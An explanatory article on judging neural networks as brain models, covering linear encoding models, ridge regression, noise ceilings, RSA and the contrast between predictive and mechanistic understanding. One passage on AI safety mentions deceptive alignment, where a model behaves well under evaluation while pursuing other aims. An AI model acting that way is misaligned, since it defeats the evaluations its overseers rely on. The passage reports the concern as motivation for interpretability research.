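# Predicting neural activity as a standard of understanding: encoding models, representational similarity and Brain-Score

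## Two ways of saying that a neural network is understood

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, whose connection strengths change during training until the program can perform a task such as naming the object in a photograph. Neuroscientists use these networks as models of the brain, particularly of vision and language. They often judge a model by how well it predicts activity recorded from a real brain, and many take good prediction as a sign that they understand the brain area. Machine learning researchers have borrowed related measures to compare artificial networks with one another. Other scientists in both fields want an explanation to describe a system's parts, what each one does, and how they together produce the system's behavior.

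### Neurons, voxels and units in one table

A stimulus is whatever the experimenter presents, such as a photograph or a spoken sentence. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send brief electrical pulses called spikes. With an electrode close to a neuron, experimenters can count its spikes in the moments after a stimulus appears. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works from outside the skull and is much coarser. It tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in small blocks of the brain called voxels, each containing a great many neurons.

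The units of an artificial network are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the stimulus as numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), and every later layer computes its own numbers from those of earlier layers. The number a unit outputs for a given stimulus is its activation. An activation corresponds to a neuron's measured response, but a researcher who has the network can read every activation exactly, as often as needed.

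Measurements from all of these sources can be arranged in a response matrix, a table with one row per stimulus and one column per neuron, voxel or unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compares artificial networks using such matrices, with examples as the stimuli. The table below shows two small response matrices with invented numbers, one for a network layer with two units and one for a single neuron.

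| Image | Unit A (activation) | Unit B (activation) | Neuron (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brick wall | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2. Face in profile | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3. Clock | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 4. Face from the front | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| 5. Dog in profile | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 6. Child's portrait | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| 7. Coffee cup | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 8. Owl | 1 | 3 | 20 |

Each column of the table gives the tuning of one unit or neuron, meaning which stimuli drive it and how strongly. Unit A seems to prefer faces and unit B round outlines. Each row gives the pattern that one stimulus evokes across the whole layer, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are columns. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Xue-Xin Wei show in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) how the tuning of the neurons determines the distances between these points. If the stimuli are lines at various angles, two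 lines 30 degrees apart evoke overlapping patterns, which lie much closer together than the patterns for two lines 90 degrees apart. Methods that predict activity work on the columns, while methods that compare similarities between stimuli start from the rows.

### Fitting a linear map and testing it on new stimuli

Suppose a neuroscientist wants to know whether the two-unit layer is a good model of the neuron. Neither unit's numbers equal the neuron's, but an exact match isn't expected. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) explains why comparing a model with a brain almost always requires some fitting. A theory may imply that certain neurons respond more to faces without specifying how much more, researchers cannot tell from anatomy which neurons those will be in a given individual, and the recordings are noisy. So the researcher fits a map from the model's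 activations to the measured responses.

The usual choice is a linear map. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For images 1 to 4, the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible give

predicted response = 4 + 6 × (unit A) + 2 × (unit B).

This yields 4, 16, 8 and 20 spikes per second, where the electrode recorded 5, 15, 7 and 21. Each prediction is off by one spike per second, but the fit had three adjustable numbers and only four responses to match, so some of this accuracy is to be expected. Real network layers often have thousands of units, and a map with more weights than stimuli can usually reproduce the responses perfectly, including their noise.

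Researchers therefore leave some stimuli out of the fitting and score the map only on those. For the held-out images 5 to 8, the formula predicts responses of 10, 24, 6 and 16, and the measured responses are 12, 20, 4 and 20. Two scores are commonly used to summarize how well the predictions match the measurements.

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and here it is 0.89. It doesn't depend on the overall level or scale of the predictions, so a map that always predicted twice the true response would still score 1.

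Variance explained is a stricter measure. The four measured responses average 14, and their squared distances from that average sum to 4 + 36 + 100 + 36 = 176. The squared prediction errors sum to 4 + 16 + 4 + 16 = 40. The map therefore leaves 40/176 of the variance unexplained and explains the other 77 percent. The same calculation gives 98 percent on the four images used for fitting, and this gap is why models are tested on held-out data. Many papers report the squared correlation, here 0.79, as variance explained, but the two measures agree only when the predictions have the right level and scale. Variance explained can also be used to compare two artificial networks. Kornblith and colleagues include among their measures the share of variance explained when every unit of one network is fitted as a weighted sum of the units of another.

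One reason to use a linear map rather than a more flexible one is that it needs little data. Another is that a very flexible map could itself perform computations that the model is supposed to account for. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of testing whether an early or a late layer of a network better matches a brain area. A powerful nonlinear map could turn the early layer's activations into the late layer's and so erase the difference under study. They conclude that the choice of map should depend on what the researcher wants to find out, and they do not recommend linear maps in every case.

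### Understanding as prediction

Some neuroscientists have defined understanding as success at this kind of test. Matteo Carandini and colleagues wrote in *Do we know what the early visual system does?* (2005) that scientists can claim to know what the visual system does "once we can predict neural responses to arbitrary stimuli". Because the stimuli must be arbitrary, a model that works only for the striped patterns of a particular laboratory would not qualify. They expected predictive models to then guide the search for the underlying biophysical mechanisms.

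This predictive standard applies across recording methods and types of model. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (Kay, Winawer and colleagues, 2013) presents an encoding model for fMRI, meaning one that predicts activity from features of the stimulus. It predicts the blood-oxygen response in early visual cortex from a grayscale image. Each step has a name and a formula, and the first applies filters for edges at different angles. Later models were more powerful but less transparent. To understand vision, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine and the University of Tübingen built a deep network that predicts neurons' responses to images, a "virtual avatar" of the population they had recorded (Medical Xpress, 2019).

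Two groups did most to bring the predictive standard to networks that engineers had developed for other purposes. xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023) recounts that in 2014 Dan Yamins, in James DiCarlo's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi, in Kriegeskorte's group, separately compared artificial networks with the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas that supports object recognition. In their method, which is now standard, researchers present the same stimuli to a brain and to a network trained on a task, record from both, and compare the responses. The results were interesting because the best networks had been trained to classify images, and researchers used neural data only to fit the final map from network to brain.

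DiCarlo's laboratory later developed Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks partly by how well they predict neural activity. Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory, also at MIT, has applied the approach to language. Kornblith and colleagues, then at Google Brain, drew explicitly on the neuroscience of similarity to design a measure for comparing artificial networks with each other.

### Understanding as knowledge of the mechanism

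The mechanistic standard requires an explanation of how the system works, which these scores alone do not provide. The philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organization. This definition now appears in the machine learning literature too, for instance in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Understanding a clock in this sense means knowing its gears, what each one turns, and how together they move the hands at the right speed. A table of the hands' positions at every hour would predict those positions perfectly without explaining how the gears produce them.

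Mechanistic interpretability aims to meet this standard for artificial networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. Researchers usually study features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a face, and it may be spread over many units. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. In one well-known circuit in a language model, several attention heads, which move information between words, together identify who receives what in sentences about giving.

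Evidence for such claims comes largely from intervention, in which researchers change part of a system, for example by silencing it or replacing its activity, and observe what follows. In the toy network above, a researcher could force unit A to zero and show the network image 4 again. If the network stops labelling the image a face, the labelling depended in some way on unit A. If nothing changes, unit A may carry information about faces that the rest of the network never uses, and its column in the response matrix would look the same in either case.

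An effect of this kind is only a first step. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three findings that reports often conflate: that a part matters to the behavior, what operation the part performs, and how the operations of several parts depend on one another. It illustrates the third with an experiment on mice by Li and colleagues. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts which movement will come. That predictive relationship doesn't show whether the activity depends on one side alone, whether both sides maintain it independently as a form of backup, or whether each side needs the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity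 did not recover before the waiting period ended. The two sides therefore act as partly redundant modules, each able to hold the plan and to restore it in the other.

No one has yet described a large AI model completely in these terms. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it may widen as models grow. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field's working belief is that networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand and that careful study can uncover, but this has not been shown for most of what large models do.

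### What "interpretable" means in the two fields

AI researchers and neuroscientists mean different things when they call a neural network interpretable. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, attribute the difference to what each field wants from a network. AI researchers who work on interpretability try to establish how a model's components contribute to its output. Neuroscientists call a network interpretable when its components correspond to something in the brain, such as a particular visual area, or to a known phenomenon, such as feedback from later areas to earlier ones.

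A network can therefore be interpretable in one sense and opaque in the other. An engineer might fully trace how a group of units helps to decide between "dog" and "wolf", but those units remain uninterpretable to a neuroscientist if they correspond to nothing measurable in a brain. Conversely, a layer may predict activity in a brain area well even though nobody knows how the layer computes its activations. Kar and colleagues add that the neuroscientific sense depends on the level of detail in the experiment. A model meant to predict voxels needs parts that correspond to brain regions, but not to single neurons.

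The neuroscientific sense is close to the predictive standard, but it requires more than good overall prediction, because the right part of the network has to match the right part of the brain. The usual evidence for a match is still a score on held-out stimuli, like the one worked out above, so in practice the two are easily confused.

Kar and colleagues hold that each field can pursue its own kind of interpretability independently. More boldly, they suggest that agreement with the primate brain might serve as one check on explanations in AI research. The field has no agreed test of a good explanation, and different methods give different explanations of the same network. They argue that it is reasonable to expect some similarity of mechanism because the errors of the best networks increasingly resemble human errors. That is a plausible guess, but the check depends on it being right.

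Another way to relate the two standards is to assign them to different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical implementation. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, sort proposals for learning from the brain by these levels and doubt that any single one will be enough to make AI safe. Zhonghao He and colleagues (2024) argued in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that brains and artificial networks both need analysis at all three levels, with different tools for each. On this view, a predictive score and a circuit diagram can both give correct information about the same network, but it is not yet settled which claims each can support.

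### Why the choice of standard matters

For much of the history of neuroscience, researchers rarely had to choose between prediction and explanation. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modeled the nerve impulse with equations in four variables. The equations predicted the shape of the impulse and explained it by a fast flow of sodium into the cell and a slower flow of potassium out. A deep network that predicts a neuron's activity offers no obvious explanation of this kind. Its builders can measure how well the network agrees with the brain, but they still have to explain both.

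Jessica Thompson of the University of Oxford argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that much of the controversy over neural networks as models of the brain is about what counts as progress in neuroscience. Two researchers can look at the same score and disagree about whether the model explains anything, and more data will not settle the disagreement. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how neuroscience has moved toward prediction while machine learning has moved toward causal explanation.

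Accurate prediction is enough for some purposes. Ivanova and colleagues describe accurate models on which a researcher could run thousands of simulated experiments, then test only the critical ones on a living brain. The model's features don't matter for this use, provided its predictions come close to the best that the data allow. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) argues that the very large models researchers now train on brain recordings will transform neuroscience only if scientists can also get theories out of them. It adds that a mechanism found inside a model can suggest experiments even if the brain turns out to work differently.

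The stakes are more practical in AI safety. Barez and colleagues note that training and testing a model on its behavior alone is not a robust defense against deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under evaluation while pursuing other aims. A developer worried about this wants to know what mechanism produces the good behavior. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether today's mechanistic methods are good enough to answer that question.

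## Encoding models: predicting activity from features of the stimulus

The weighted sum that predicted a neuron's spikes from two units was a very small encoding model. Real ones have thousands of features and make separate predictions for thousands of voxels or neurons, but researchers fit and test them in the same way. They also work out how close the predictions come to the best accuracy possible with noisy recordings.

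### Fitting the model

The rule that turns a stimulus into numbers defines the feature space. A researcher can write this rule by hand, for example as a bank of filters that each respond to edges of one orientation and size, or use the activations of one layer of a trained network. Most of the scientific content lies in this choice, since the later steps are much the same for any features.

Stories and films need extra preparation, because blood oxygen follows neural activity with a delay of several seconds. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) describe the usual solution in *LITcoder*, a software library for building encoding models. A language model, a network trained to predict text, produces activations for three or four word fragments per second of speech, but the scanner records the brain only once every 1.5 to 2 seconds, so researchers average or sum the activations that fall within each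 scan. They also add the features of several earlier scans as extra columns, so that the regression can estimate each voxel's delay from the data. In two of the three datasets that Binhuraib and colleagues tested, predictions improved as these columns reached further back, up to about 9 to 12 seconds.

The researcher then fits one set of weights for each voxel or neuron. Ridge regression is still the workhorse for this step, according to *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia* (2026). Let X be the table of features, with one row per stimulus and one column per feature, let y be one voxel's responses, and let w be the weights. After subtracting the average from y and from every column of X, ridge regression finds the weights that minimize

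‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty λ that the researcher sets. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. With λ at zero this is ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when there are more features than stimuli. Any λ above zero gives a single solution and pulls the weights toward zero. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, note that this amounts to assuming beforehand that the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero.

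The penalty worsens the fit to the training data but is meant to improve predictions on new data. Both effects appear when we apply the formula to the eight invented images from the earlier example, fitting on images 1 to 4 and testing on images 5 to 8.

| Penalty λ | Weight on unit A | Weight on unit B | Squared error, fitted images | Squared error, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
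| 1 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 44 | 66 |

A small penalty slightly improves predictions for the held-out images, while a large one makes them worse. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They set aside each portion of the fitting data in turn and choose the λ that gives the best predictions for the portions set aside, without using the test stimuli.

The last step is to score the predictions on held-out stimuli, voxel by voxel. How far the result generalizes depends on how the test stimuli differ from those used for fitting. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish new measurements of the same stimuli, new stimuli of the same kind, and stimuli of a different kind. A model that passes only the first and easiest of these tests supports claims only about the stimuli in the experiment. For stories, researchers also need to hold out whole stories or unbroken stretches, because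 neighboring moments resemble each other and randomly dividing them between fitting and testing inflates the score.

### Estimating the noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.45 may be poor or excellent, depending on how noisy the recording is. Suppose a model reaches 0.45 on a voxel with a split-half reliability of 0.60, where the measured response to each test stimulus is an average over several presentations. The researcher uses this reliability to find the ceiling, which is the highest correlation the noise allows. It is calculated by splitting the presentations into two halves, averaging the responses to each stimulus within each half, and correlating the two sets of averages across stimuli.

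Each half contains only half the data, so 0.60 understates how reliable the full average is. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

full-data reliability = (2 × 0.60) / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

Three quarters of the variance in the averaged responses is therefore signal, which would recur if the experiment were repeated, and one quarter is noise. A perfect model would predict all of the signal and none of the noise, so its correlation with the measured responses, called the noise ceiling, would be the square root of 0.75, or 0.866. Dividing 0.45 by 0.866 gives a normalized score of 0.52. The model thus explains 0.52², or 27 percent, of the variance that any model could explain.

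A researcher who left out the square root and used the reliability of 0.75 as the ceiling would report 0.60 instead of 0.52. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by van Bree and colleagues showing that this mistake is common and has inflated scores.

The ceiling is itself an estimate, and Maier and colleagues found that the usual methods underestimate it in several common situations. They derived formulas for the values these methods should give, checked them on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known, and then compared the pattern with three real datasets. In the first, one person saw 100 images 12 times each during fMRI. In the second, another person saw 200 images 80 times each during electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the third, 16 people watched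 the same 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock* in a scanner.

The split-half method works well when every presentation evokes the same underlying response with the same amount of noise, which is roughly true when one person sees a picture repeatedly under the same conditions. It fails when each repetition comes from a different person. People's brains are organized differently, so averaging cancels part of the real signal, and the method treats the differences between people as noise. The resulting error shrinks as the number of repetitions grows. Maier and colleagues add that a similar problem may partly arise within one person, since a picture can evoke a different response once it has become familiar.

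Many language experiments play each story only once to each person, so researchers need a way to estimate the ceiling from single presentations. One method, which Brain-Score has used, fits a linear map from other people's brain activity to one person's. The researcher repeats this with larger and larger groups and extends the resulting curve to an infinite number of people. Maier and colleagues found that this method also sets the ceiling too low. It depends on the assumption that the benefit of adding people levels off quickly, and it doesn't account for the errors that build up as the map gains predictors. They suggest that this may be why published models often score above their estimated ceiling.

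Estimates can also be too high. Noise shared by several presentations, such as a slow drift in the scanner, looks like signal and raises every estimate. Weak signals in short recordings can also raise the split-half estimate.

A ceiling that is too low makes a model look closer to complete than it is. When researchers can establish only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalized one. In the worked example, that interval would be 0.45 to 0.52 if the responses came from different people. Maier and colleagues did not test language experiments or recordings from electrodes inside the brain, so the size of the error in those settings is still unknown.

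### What encoding and decoding each license

A decoding model predicts a property of the stimulus from measured activity. In *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (2011), Naselaris, Kay and colleagues describe encoding and decoding as complementary operations. Linear decoders were then the most popular way to look for information in fMRI data, and they contrast these with the newer encoding model, which describes what each voxel's activity represents.

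A successful decoder shows that a brain region contains some information in a form the decoder can use, but how much more it shows depends on the test. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that if a linear decoder can tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog, we learn almost nothing about the region, because even the retina responds differently to any two photographs. If the decoder is trained on some cats and dogs and then succeeds on others, the region carries information about the category. Because the decoder is linear, a neuron that received input from enough of the region could read out that information with a weighted sum.

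Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that encoding models can support stronger conclusions about computation than decoding models can. An encoding model of vision runs from stimulus to activity, as the brain does, so it can express a theory of how the brain produces its responses. A decoder that recovers the picture from activity runs in the opposite direction and cannot be such a theory, though a decoder that predicts a person's behavior from brain activity can. An encoding model also has to account for a voxel's whole response, while a decoder only has to recover the one property it is built to decode.

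A significant score does not guarantee this advantage. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "single-model-significance fallacy" for treating above-chance prediction as support for a model. Even a bad model can predict some of the activity, especially if it has many fitted weights, and its success may show only that the region carries information about the stimulus, which a decoder could also show. They recommend testing several models on the same data and comparing how much of the explainable variance each captures.

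### From photographs to stories

In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) did much to establish encoding models by using them to decode which photograph a person was looking at. They scanned two people, both authors of the study, while the two looked at 1,750 photographs. For every voxel in three early visual areas, they fitted a model based on Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges at a particular place, orientation and scale. They then showed each person 120 new photographs. The models predicted the pattern of activity that each photograph should evoke, and a computer picked the one whose predicted pattern correlated best with the measured pattern.

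It picked correctly for 110 of the 120 photographs (92 percent) for one person and 86 (72 percent) for the other, where guessing would give 0.8 percent. These rates are for responses averaged over 13 presentations. With a single presentation, they were 51 and 32 percent. When Kay and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000, accuracy for the first person fell only from 92 to 82 percent, and most mistakes confused photographs that looked alike.

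Early visual areas are laid out like a map of the visual field, so the method might have detected only where the bright parts of each picture were. Kay and colleagues tested this with a simpler model that kept the location and size of each voxel's receptive field but dropped orientation and scale. They extrapolated that this model's accuracy would fall to 10 percent with about 126,000 candidate pictures, while the full model's would fall that far only with about three billion, so location alone could not account for the result.

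However, success at this task isn't evidence for Gabor filters in particular. *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* (2023) reports 116 and 109 correct out of 120 on the same task, using features from a network that learned its own filters.

*Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (Huth, de Heer and colleagues, 2016) applied the approach to language. Seven people listened to more than two hours of stories from a radio program. The researchers gave each word a list of features by counting how often it occurs near each of 985 common words in a large body of text. Words with related meanings get similar lists. The lists for "month" and "week" correlate at 0.74, while those for "month" and "tall" correlate at −0.22. The regression also included the rate of speech and the sounds of the words, so that their effects would not be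 mistaken for effects of meaning. The models predicted activity across large parts of both hemispheres during a ten-minute story that had not been used to fit them.

Huth and colleagues then examined the models' weights and found about four dimensions of meaning that the seven people shared. The strongest ran from words about people and social life to words about places, numbers and physical qualities. They used these dimensions to draw an atlas of 77 areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right, each responding most strongly to certain topics. The accuracy of such an atlas depends on how far the fitted weights can be trusted.

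### Larger language models predict better

Later researchers replaced word counts with the activations of language models, which change with a word's context. They also collected more data per person. *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, for instance, released about six hours of recordings from each of eight people as they listened to 27 stories.

In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) tested whether larger language models provide better features, using fMRI recordings from three people. The models ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Over this range, the correlation between predicted and held-out responses rose by about 15 percent, increasing with the logarithm of model size. If the gain was even, each tenfold increase in size added roughly 6 percent. Predictions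 also improved roughly logarithmically with the amount of fMRI data recorded from each person.

They also estimated noise ceilings and concluded that their best models were close to the maximum in some areas, including higher auditory cortex. The findings of Maier and colleagues are a reason for caution, since an underestimated ceiling would make a model look closer to the maximum than it is.

Binhuraib and colleagues later found that larger models also usually predict better within Pythia, another family of language models. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) likewise reports that the scaling law generally holds within a family. Between families, however, newer models such as Mistral and Qwen predict better than older ones from the OPT family. The largest Mistral model in one comparison had about half the parameters of an OPT model that did worse on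 language tasks. Size may therefore matter mainly as a rough proxy for how well a model handles language.

Scaling has improved the predictions but made the features harder to interpret. Researchers can explain what it means for a word to occur often near "mother", but not what most of the thousands of activations in a layer of a large language model mean.

### What a fitted model explains

The obvious way to interpret an encoding model is to say that the brain area represents the model's features. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call this the "feature fallacy", a term they take from Jörn Diedrichsen. The toy example shows why the inference fails. The fitted model was

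predicted response = 4 + 6 × (unit A) + 2 × (unit B).

Now replace the two units with their sum and their difference. The formula

predicted response = 4 + 4 × (A + B) + 2 × (A − B)

gives exactly the same predictions for every image. If unit A stands for faces and unit B for round outlines, the data support "the neuron combines faces and roundness" no better than "the neuron combines two mixtures of faces and roundness". A ridge penalty rules out some of the alternatives, because it prefers features that need only small weights. It leaves infinitely many others. Dividing both the sum and the difference by √2, for example, makes the penalty the same as for the original pair, and ridge regression then gives identical predictions at every value of λ.

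Another problem with the individual weights is that each one depends on which other features are in the model. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a voxel that responds only to faces. A model might predict its activity from words that have nothing to do with faces, if those words tend to go with scenes where faces appear. The same problem could affect the atlas of Huth and colleagues, who used the weights to infer what each area responds to most. In support of the atlas, a version built from six people predicted activity in the seventh. But all seven had listened to the same stories, so an accidental correlation between two topics in those stories could have distorted the weights in the same way for everyone.

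In 2026, three groups tried to learn more from encoding models than a prediction score. Each studied a different question: which features to use, how many dimensions the prediction needs, and whether people can understand the computation that produces the features.

#### Features with names

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a language model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often name such a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The brain data came from eight people who had listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution scanner. For each voxel, the method selected a handful of features and fitted a ridge regression to predict the voxel's response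 from them. The regression always included surprisal, a measure of how low a probability a language model assigns to the words of a sentence.

An average of 18 features per voxel, out of about 32,000, predicted the responses about as well as the full set of activations. Surprisal alone was enough to predict voxels that respond more to sentences that are hard to process, but voxels that respond to abstract or concrete meaning needed other features too. Among 160 "abstract" voxels, the method selected a feature for scenes and locations with a negative sign in 156, and a feature for emotions and relationships with a positive sign in 144.

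Lepori and colleagues also examined voxels that respond reliably to language but fit neither description. They found a group of 32 that seemed to respond more strongly to sentences about people, then searched for the same profile elsewhere in the brain. They found it clearly in five of the eight participants. In those five, 80 percent of the matching voxels lay in a region that earlier studies had linked to reasoning about other minds, compared with 23 percent of voxels that the same features predicted well but with a different pattern of signs. Because the search used no anatomical information, this overlap is better evidence for the interpretation than the prediction score is. However, the participants did not do a separate task to locate that region in their own brains, so the link remains suggestive.

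The method is still subject to the feature fallacy. Its interpretations are limited to the features that the autoencoder produces, some of which nobody has managed to interpret. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that when two features are almost equally informative, the kind of regression used to select features may pick one of them arbitrarily.

#### A few dimensions do the work

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, first looked for the smallest set of directions in a language model's activations that predicts neural activity as well as all the activations do, rather than trying to name single features. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, like the sum A + B above. Their data came from electrodes inside the brains of people listening to a podcast or watching a film, and from fMRI during stories.

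In all three datasets, 1 to 3 percent of the original number of dimensions was enough, or about 20 dimensions on average for the podcast. It usually took hundreds of the directions along which the activations themselves vary most to reach the same accuracy. Directions found in one group of people also worked well for a person left out of the group, once the researchers had fitted new weights for that person. They carried over less well from one dataset to another.

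This approach suits the data because a regression cannot tell A and B from their sum and difference, but it can identify the space that both pairs span. It is harder to establish what that space contains. Paris and Finn found that they could decode the loudness of the speech better from the predictive directions than from an equal number of high-variance ones, even though the language model had received only a transcript. Presumably some property of the words correlates with loudness, and the regression kept it because loudness affects the listener's brain. A researcher who knew only the score could easily have concluded that the language model represented sound.

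It is also unclear why so few dimensions are enough. The recordings may be too coarse to show more, or the language models may lack much of what the brain represents. Paris and Finn say their analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations.

#### Models that a person can read

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write models directly in code, without training them, and revise them in response to a score. To test whether the final models were understandable, they had the agent describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session of the agent rebuild the model from that description alone. Other researchers score written explanations of artificial neurons in a similar way, but here the description has to be detailed enough to rebuild a whole model.

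They first tried this on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, for 13 tasks such as sorting, multiplication and finding a greatest common divisor. The original and rebuilt models all solved every test example. On four language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the originals were cruder and the rebuilt models lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average.

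For vision, the agent wrote code to compute features, and a fixed program fitted a ridge regression from them to fMRI responses from five people. After 600 rounds, the code had 865 lines and 14 named computations, including Gabor filters, color contrast and the curvature of contours. The model's predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.488. Versions rebuilt from a 185-word summary reached 0.451, so the summary captured most of what mattered for prediction. But it described only the features, not the almost 10,000 weights that the regression still had to fit for each voxel.

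Mehta and colleagues also tested the same features on a second dataset, collected from different people. In early visual areas the features reached 0.443, ahead of the best of seven classical models (0.400) and level with AlexNet, a network trained to recognize objects. In later visual areas they reached 0.317, compared with 0.256 for the best classical model and 0.391 for AlexNet. A readable model can thus match an opaque one in early areas, where the brain's processing is relatively simple, but not yet in later areas. Readability also helped reveal errors. When the agent's score suddenly jumped on a story-listening dataset, the code showed that the new features encoded only a word's position in the story, which tracked an artifact of the scan.

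Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene in any brain and that their results do not identify a unique causal mechanism. Their visual model illustrates the second limitation. In the primary visual cortex, where Kay and colleagues had succeeded with Gabor filters alone, the regression assigned 38 percent of the prediction to features describing local shading and only about 10 percent to one of the main sets of Gabor features. Most of this division reflects how the regression split credit among the 14 computations, which overlap heavily. When they removed those Gabor features and refitted the model, the other computations made up for nearly all of the loss.

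## Representational similarity analysis: comparing patterns of similarity

Encoding models need a fitted map because nobody knows in advance which model unit corresponds to which neuron or voxel. Comparing two brains raises the same problem. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that a neuron-to-neuron match between individuals cannot exist, since individuals have different numbers of neurons. If a monkey and a person see the same photographs, the rows of their response matrices correspond because each row is a photograph, but the columns, which are neurons or voxels, do not.

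Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching individual units in one to units in the other. For each system, the researcher measures how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ, then checks whether the same pairs evoke similar responses in both systems. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* as a common way to relate brain recordings, behavior and computer models.

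### A worked example with four stimuli

Suppose a system has two units and we measure each activation relative to that unit's average, so that a negative number means a below-average response. Unit A responds more to animals than to artifacts, and unit B responds more to large things than to small ones. The last two columns show the four points after a 45-degree rotation around the origin.

| Stimulus | Unit A | Unit B | Unit A, rotated | Unit B, rotated |
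|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Mouse | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Car | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Key | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Before the rotation, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance is √(0² + 2²) = 2 between the horse and the mouse, and √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 between the horse and the key. The distances for all pairs make up the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table of how differently the system responds to each pair of stimuli.

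| | Horse | Mouse | Car | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Mouse | 2 | 0 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Car | 2 | 2.83 | 0 | 2 |
| Key | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two halves of the table mirror each other, so four stimuli give six distinct numbers, and n stimuli give n(n − 1)/2.

The rotation changes the tuning of both units. Unit A now responds most to the mouse and least to the car, and it does not distinguish the horse from the key. Neither unit separates animals from artifacts any more. But every cell of the RDM is unchanged. For instance, the horse is now at (0, 1.41) and the mouse at (1.41, 0), and they are still 2 apart. Tuning determines the distances, as Kriegeskorte and Wei showed, but different tunings can produce the same distances.

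A neuron that received input from both units could still distinguish animals from artifacts, because the sum of the two rotated activations is 1.41 for each animal and −1.41 for each artifact.

### Choosing a distance and a correlation

To compare two systems, the researcher lists the distances from each RDM in the same order and correlates the two lists. Suppose a second system has the same two units as the first had before rotation, except that its unit A responds twice as strongly.

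| Pair | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Horse and mouse | 2 | 2 |
| Car and key | 2 | 2 |
| Horse and car | 2 | 4 |
| Mouse and key | 2 | 4 |
| Horse and key | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| Mouse and car | 2.83 | 4.47 |

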